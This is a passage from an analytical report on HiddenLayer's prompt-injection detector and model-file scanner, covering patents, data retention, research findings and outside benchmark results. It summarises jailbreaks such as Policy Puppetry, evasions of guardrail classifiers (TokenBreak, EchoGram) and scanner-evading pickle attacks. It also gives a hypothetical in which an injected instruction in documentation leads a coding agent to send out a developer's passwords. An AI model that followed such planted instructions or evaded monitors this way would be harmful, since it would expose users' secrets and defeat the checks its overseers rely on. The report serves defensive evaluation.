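The patent's claims, which define what it legally protects, require an ensemble of at least two classifiers, each trained on a different type of attack, and a response that depends on which type they find. The description lists seven types, such as assigning the model an unrelated persona or hiding a request in encrypted text. It also describes an arrangement that uses less computation, in which a simple classifier checks every prompt and a more computationally intensive one identifies the type of attack only in those that look malicious.

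Besides blocking a prompt, the system could block the sender's network address or quietly alter the sender's later prompts to make them harmless. An attacker whose prompts were altered would still receive answers and might not notice the detection.

The patent covers many variations, and HiddenLayer's product may use a few of them or none. The company's descriptions don't settle which, since the FAQ refers to one classification model while Pearcy writes of "various detector ensembles". According to the FAQ, the detections are mainly semantic, which is consistent with the use of embeddings.

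A related patent, *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, describes a different approach, which classifies a prompt by the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. The approach also extends to images and audio. A company that rents a model from OpenAI normally cannot see those internal numbers, so the patent allows for a stand-in, such as a compressed copy of the model, but this still requires access to a suitable model.

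### Versions and languages

HiddenLayer replaced or improved the classifier several times between October 2024 and June 2025. Two of the changes reveal something about earlier versions.

AIDR has two scanning modes. The faster one, Quick Scan, began checking the whole input on 3 April 2025. Before then, it read only the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly the first 400 words of English. It would have missed an injection on the third page of a document, which is a serious limitation against indirect attacks. HiddenLayer warned that long prompts would take longer after the change. The other mode, Full Scan, also checks the text a second time with punctuation and other symbols removed.

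Version 5 of the classifier followed on 26 June 2025. HiddenLayer says this version resists an evasion method called TokenBreak, raises far fewer false alarms and recognises more attacks in languages other than English. The company gives no figures for these improvements in its release notes, which run to October 2025, so a buyer cannot tell from them what the false positive rate was before or after the update.

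HiddenLayer trains the classifier explicitly on English, German, Italian, Spanish, French, Korean and Japanese. The list omits Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. The classifier may work in other languages, because its training data includes more than those listed, but HiddenLayer neither tests nor guarantees its performance in them. This gap matters even to a bank whose customers write only in English, because an attacker can use any language the protected model understands.

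### What HiddenLayer keeps

The way a customer installs AIDR determines which data leaves its systems:

| Installation | What HiddenLayer receives and keeps |
|---|---|
| Prompt Analyzer as a cloud service | The prompts it analyses, which HiddenLayer stores to improve its products |
| On the customer's servers, hybrid mode (the default) | Detections, along with prompts and outputs unless the customer switches this off |
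| On the customer's servers, disconnected mode | Nothing |

HiddenLayer's guide and FAQ differ on which prompts and outputs the company collects in hybrid mode. The guide refers to those "from detections", while the FAQ describes collecting them from a hybrid deployment in general. Even text from detections could include sensitive material, since a Social Security number in a prompt can itself trigger a detection. Neither document specifies whether HiddenLayer removes such data before storing the text.

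This is hard to reconcile with the company's marketing. In a data sheet covering both predictive and generative models, HiddenLayer promises that AIDR observes only "vectorized inputs" and "does not need access to AI data". That describes MLDR fairly well, but it cannot describe a product that searches prompts for personal data and, by default, keeps some of those prompts. HiddenLayer makes a similar promise in a later data sheet for the whole platform, offering protection "without accessing private data or models".

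Customers with strict requirements can avoid collection by using disconnected mode, turning collection off in hybrid mode or, since November 2025, installing the edition for networks without internet access. But they have to choose one of these options, and a customer who relied on the data sheet might not know that.

### Research on models and guardrails

HiddenLayer's researchers also look for weaknesses in language models and in the software that guards them. Three of their findings bear directly on AIDR.

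Kristin Sestito (2025) reports in *Universal Bypass Discovery* that a single technique, Policy Puppetry (there called "Prompt Puppetry"), overcame the safety training of nearly all major models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The models produced dangerous information they should have withheld, and revealed their system prompts. An attacker did not need to know which model an application used. Sestito expects developers to have trouble fixing the problem, because retraining a model against one trick tends to leave room for another.

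Those models are now old. On its news page, HiddenLayer introduces a podcast with its chief executive, Chris Sestito, and mentions a jailbreak from two years ago that "still works on every major model". It doesn't name the technique or give test results there.

HiddenLayer uses Policy Puppetry to argue for external monitoring. The finding shows that safety training alone was not enough, but it does not establish whether an external monitor does better. The company's other two findings show that monitors have weaknesses too.

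TokenBreak exploits how a classifier splits text into tokens. Small changes to the text can make some classifiers label an attack harmless, while the language model behind them still interprets it correctly and responds. The researchers found that the weakness depends on the splitting method, which usually follows from the type of model, so both defenders and attackers can predict which classifiers are vulnerable. HiddenLayer built protection into version 5 but did not disclose whether earlier versions were vulnerable.

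*EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) describes a way to reverse the verdicts of two common kinds of guardrail, trained text classifiers and language models that act as judges. The method works because developers train these systems in similar ways. An attacker can use it to get harmful text approved or to make harmless text set off alarms. A security team that receives thousands of false alarms may start to ignore them or switch off blocking.

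AIDR's injection detector is a trained text classifier, so it belongs to one of the two groups. That does not prove it is vulnerable, and HiddenLayer has had more time than others to defend it. Kenneth Yeung, who co-wrote the research, is a co-inventor on the classifier's patent.

### Tool calls and coding agents

In 2026, HiddenLayer extended its runtime product from single prompts to whole sessions to cover agents. A gateway can hold back a chatbot's answer, but an agent takes actions while it works, and the harm may come several steps after the injection.

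Part of this extension works through gateways. TrueFoundry can have AIDR check what a model sends to a tool and what the tool returns. In June, HiddenLayer announced that it was working with the data company Databricks to add its detection to Databricks' gateway. For HiddenLayer to connect the steps of one session, TrueFoundry's users must attach the same conversation identifier to every request. Otherwise, each call appears in HiddenLayer's console as a separate event.

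Agent Harness Security, which HiddenLayer launched on 3 August, works inside coding agents. HiddenLayer's *Secure the AI Harness Behind Autonomous Agents* gives Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot as examples. A harness is the software around a model that supplies it with files, memory and tools and carries out its actions. The product connects to hooks provided by the agents' makers, which let other software inspect or change what an agent is about to do.

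Suppose an attacker hides an instruction to send out the developer's passwords in a project's documentation, and an agent reads it. Reading the file does no harm. Twenty minutes later, the agent runs a command that contacts an unfamiliar server, which might also look normal on its own. Purewal (2026), in *Agent Harness Security*, says the product connects such events across the session. This could supply some of the information about origin that a classifier lacks when it judges a single passage, but HiddenLayer has not published how it makes these connections or how often they are correct.

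The product can block an action, remove secrets before the model sees them, or add a correction that steers the agent away from a poisoned tool result. HiddenLayer prefers the last two for long automated jobs, because a block may halt the work until a developer steps in. But these two options carry more risk if the correction fails, since the agent keeps running.

Whether HiddenLayer can block a command depends on the agent. If the agent's maker offers a hook that reports a command but cannot stop it, HiddenLayer can only raise an alert. A company that uses several coding agents may therefore find that the same policy blocks a command in one and only records it in another. According to Purewal, the product shows which policies it enforced and which the agent's platform limited.

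## What the company claims and what outsiders have tested

HiddenLayer publishes far more about what its products look for than about how accurate they are. Web searches in December 2026 found no recall, false positive rate or latency figures for AIDR or Model Scanner, either from the company or from an outside tester. HiddenLayer may give these figures to customers in private. It did publish a 96.4% figure for Model Genealogy, but that measures how often the method recognised a model's family, not how often it detected malicious files.

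### Claims without measurements

In an older AIDR data sheet, HiddenLayer promises no "performance overhead" for the customer's models. That may be true of the models themselves, since AIDR runs outside them, but users still wait while a gateway holds their prompt for checking. Without a latency figure, a buyer can't tell whether the wait is a few milliseconds or a full second.

Some numbers online are easy to mistake for test results of HiddenLayer's product, AIDR. CrowdStrike advertises 99% detection of prompt attacks and a latency of 100 milliseconds or less, but those figures are for its own product, which has the same name. Daily AI Bites' *10 AI Security Tools That Actually Catch Prompt Injection (Tested)* gives HiddenLayer's product a score of "37/47" and calls its detection rate slightly lower than competitor Lakera's. The entry misnames the product and doesn't give the rate, so the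 score is very weak evidence.

HiddenLayer has published advice on testing prompt injection detectors with public datasets. It warns that these datasets become less useful as vendors train on them, that many of their attacks are weak or come from hacking contests, and that people tend to overestimate defences. To check data quality, the company's researchers sent samples from the datasets to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash and counted refusals. On average, the models refused 66% of the malicious prompts from Qualifire, a benchmark the researchers recommend, and 27% of those from HackAPrompt, which they advise against.

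The researchers mention that they develop their own detection model, but they give no results for it. Their reasons for distrusting public benchmarks are good reasons to discount a high score but weaker reasons to publish no score, especially on a dataset the company recommends to buyers.

### Outside tests of prompt filters

Several outsiders have compared AIDR's competitors. Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, found 13 add-on tools that filter a language model's inputs and outputs in an August 2024 search. They tested seven with 500 prompts, 379 of them malicious. They wrote some of the prompts by hand, generated others with attack software, and aimed them at four imaginary applications, such as a banking chatbot. The table gives results for six of the tools when they received each prompt without the application's system prompt.

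| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuff | 84.0% | 68.0% | 29.33 |
| LLM Guard | 60.4% | 12.3% | 1.59 |
| Vigil | 51.6% | 9.0% | 2.94 |
| Lakera Guard | 50.1% | 5.7% | 0.07 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36.4% | 6.6% | 0.35 |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30.0% | 8.2% | 0.25 |

The two scanners in LangKit, the seventh tool, caught 22% and 13% of the attacks. Rebuff caught the most but also flagged two-thirds of harmless prompts, and it took half a minute per prompt, which would be too slow for a chatbot.

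The results also depended heavily on the test. When Palit and Woods added the system prompts, Lakera Guard's recall rose to 70.9% and its false positive rate to 14.0%. On a public dataset from the company deepset, its recall was similar (70.7%), but its false positive rate was only 0.7%. Palit and Woods suspect that many of the tools had been trained on that dataset. HiddenLayer's guide lists the dataset under "Use With Caution" because most of its attacks try to provoke politically biased answers.

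The six untested tools were all proprietary. Palit and Woods asked the vendors for trial or limited access, and say the tools went untested because of a lack of response. Only four of the nine proprietary vendors offered free trials. HiddenLayer was not among the 13, so the study is not evidence that it refused to take part, although it had launched AIDR for generative AI five months before the search.

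Two other comparisons also left HiddenLayer out, and they show that results for the same product can vary widely between tests. The consultancy Wavestone tested nine guardrails in their default settings for its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. LLM Guard let every prompt through, though Palit and Woods had rated it one of the two best tools overall. Azure Content Safety flagged none of the harmless prompts in Wavestone's dataset, but it flagged 24 of 166 in *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues counted even the lowest level of harmful content as a block and drew their harmless prompts from datasets of attacks, so many were borderline.

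Li and colleagues tested four products, and the one sold by their employer came first. Its recall was 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for Lakera Guard, 87.2% for Amazon's product and 83.9% for Azure's. It classified 150 harmless prompts correctly, one more than Amazon's product. Their employer also chose the data and relabelled it by hand, which is reason enough to treat small differences as ties.

*Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025), a market review for the analyst firm KuppingerCole, rates nine vendors and lists HiddenLayer, without a rating, among 15 "Vendors to Watch". The entry cites the founders' experience and the company's patents, large customers and investors. Care also writes that indirect injection and model extraction remain largely unprotected across the market. HiddenLayer sells protection against both, but the review doesn't show whether it is an exception.

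### How many alerts would be real

When attacks are rare, even a 1% false positive rate is costly. The share of alerts that are real is:

**(recall × attacks) ÷ (recall × attacks + false positive rate × harmless prompts)**

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. These are not figures for AIDR.

| Recall | False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
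|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9.1% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47.4% |

Perfect recall barely helps the security team, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% makes almost half the alerts real. The share of real alerts also depends on how common attacks are. With 100 attacks in the million instead of 1,000, fewer than 1% of alerts from the detector in the first row would be real.

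Small tests can't establish a false alarm rate as low as 0.1%. Azure Prompt Shield flagged none of the 399 harmless prompts in the deepset dataset. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Here that is 0.75%, or some 7,500 false alerts in the example above. A vendor would need roughly 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm to support a claim of 0.1%. Qualifire, the benchmark HiddenLayer recommends, contains about that many.

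### Outside tests of file scanners

Scans of model files also produce false alarms. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected popular models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to June 2026. The site's own pickle scan had returned results for 8,859 files and labelled 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 and found nothing malicious.

In one study, researchers built a benchmark of 1,051 models, 959 harmless and 92 malicious, and ran three open-source scanners on it. A few months earlier, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) had tested the same three scanners in *ShadowPickle*, using 3,000 harmless models and 3,000 they had made malicious. Neither study included HiddenLayer's Model Scanner.

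| Scanner | Recall, ShadowPickle | False positive rate, ShadowPickle | Recall, DITTO | False positive rate, DITTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0% | 0% | 100% | 28.7% |
| ModelScan | 0% | 0% | 91.6% | 4.9% |
| Fickling | 100% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 99.5% |

PickleScan caught every malicious model in one study and none in the other. Pradhan and colleagues designed three new kinds of attack to get past scanners, while most of the malicious models in the DITTO benchmark use methods that researchers had already described. The harmless models also differ. Pradhan and colleagues used only models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged, and one of those scanners is a version of PickleScan, so PickleScan's perfect record on them is partly circular. Qin and colleagues included many files that Hugging Face had failed to scan or had wrongly labelled unsafe.

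The DITTO rates also cover only the files each scanner processed. ModelScan failed on 218 of the 1,051 files, and a company would have to decide whether to block or allow them. Fickling's high recall is of little practical use because it flags nearly every model.

Other approaches did better, at a cost:

- ModelTracer, which runs each model and watches what it does, caught 89.4% of the ShadowPickle attacks with no false alarms. Running a hostile file safely requires an isolated environment.
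- PyTorch's restricted loader, which permits only a short list of functions, stopped 68.0% of the attacks and rejected 1.8% of the harmless models.
- Qin and colleagues' own tool, DITTO, traces how a pickle would use each suspicious function and asks a language model to judge the result. It missed none of the 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, but took about four seconds per file, against a quarter of a second or less for the others. With a different language model it missed 24 of the 92.

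Commercial scanners have had less testing. Pradhan and colleagues uploaded a few examples to Hugging Face, where five scanners checked them. Only the site's version of PickleScan flagged any, marking two of the three kinds of attack as suspicious. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested 11 files with four scanners at Hugging Face, including those of the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Of the seven malicious files, the site labelled four "Unsafe" and two "Safe", and gave no verdict on the last because one scanner never finished. It also labelled two of the four harmless files "Unsafe". Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a "Safe" label can be wrong. Both malicious files labelled "Safe" used the skops format, which none of the scanners supported.

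### How far these results apply to Model Scanner

PickleScan scored 0% on one set of malicious pickles and 100% on another, so neither figure is a reasonable guess for a proprietary scanner with different rules. The kinds of failure are more informative, because some of them follow from how file scanners work.

The ShadowPickle attacks depend partly on code outside the model file, so a scanner that reads only that file lacks some of the evidence. It can still flag a reference to an unfamiliar function, as the hosted version of PickleScan did, but this works less well when the function looks familiar. Model Scanner's 2025 documentation describes growing lists of dangerous functions and says the scanner skips many accompanying scripts, so there is good reason to suspect that it would have trouble detecting at least some of these attacks. HiddenLayer could have added a defence since then.

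Model Scanner might have done better than its competitors on the files that Digregorio and colleagues used. HiddenLayer lists skops among the formats the scanner covers, so it would at least have tried to inspect the two malicious files that Hugging Face labeled safe, though a scanner that supports a format can still miss a new flaw in it. HiddenLayer had also added a detection for one of the Keras flaws, CVE-2025-1550, in April 2025. JFrog's scanner missed that exploit in a test weeks after the flaw became public.

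False alarms are harder to predict. In the DITTO study, all three open-source scanners flagged harmless image models made with Ultralytics software, because these models use a general-purpose Python function that attackers also use. In April 2025 HiddenLayer added detections for functions in Ultralytics' own library that can run malicious code. These detections could also flag harmless models if they check only a function's name and not the input it receives. A customer could find out by running the scanner on a large set of harmless models, using Qin and colleagues' benchmark.

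### What the endorsements assess

The most substantial endorsement comes from Microsoft, which adopted Model Scanner for the open models in its Azure AI catalogue. According to Dang, the scanner checks models for malware, vulnerabilities and backdoors before they enter Microsoft's curated collection. In HiddenLayer's press release, Microsoft's Sarah Bird says that developers need proactive security tools to deploy models safely. Microsoft presumably examined the scanner before relying on it, but the searches found no test results from Microsoft. Microsoft's venture fund has also invested in HiddenLayer.

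The scanning doesn't cover Microsoft's whole catalogue. In March 2025 Ng (2025), a Microsoft employee, noticed that a widely used text model had not been scanned and asked on the company's public forum whether it was unsafe (*When Open-Sourced models in Azure AI Foundry model catalog*). VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* notes that a Microsoft post from the same month says the company scans its "highest-visibility models". The dated statements that name HiddenLayer's scanner are from before March 2025, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still uses it in December 2026, or for how many models.

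HiddenLayer says on its website that the label on a scanned model's page verifies that the model is "free from vulnerabilities, malicious code, and tampering". No scanner can verify all of that, and HiddenLayer's console no longer uses the word "safe". Such labels probably still influence people. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people with experience of loading or sharing models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which scans its files.

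HiddenLayer (2026) announced in June that it had become "Awardable" on the Pentagon's Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, a catalogue of pitch videos that defence officials can browse when buying AI products. Assessors score the videos competitively, and HiddenLayer's describes its platform. The status is not a contract, but it makes it easier for a defence agency to give HiddenLayer one. The announcement doesn't mention any test of the software against attacks.

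The OECD's catalogue page, *HiddenLayer AISec Platform*, carries a disclaimer that the OECD does not vet or endorse the tools listed, and its section for users' experiences is empty. HiddenLayer won its best-known award, the RSA conference's Innovation Sandbox, almost a year before it launched AIDR for generative AI, so the judges could not have assessed how well that product detects prompt injection.
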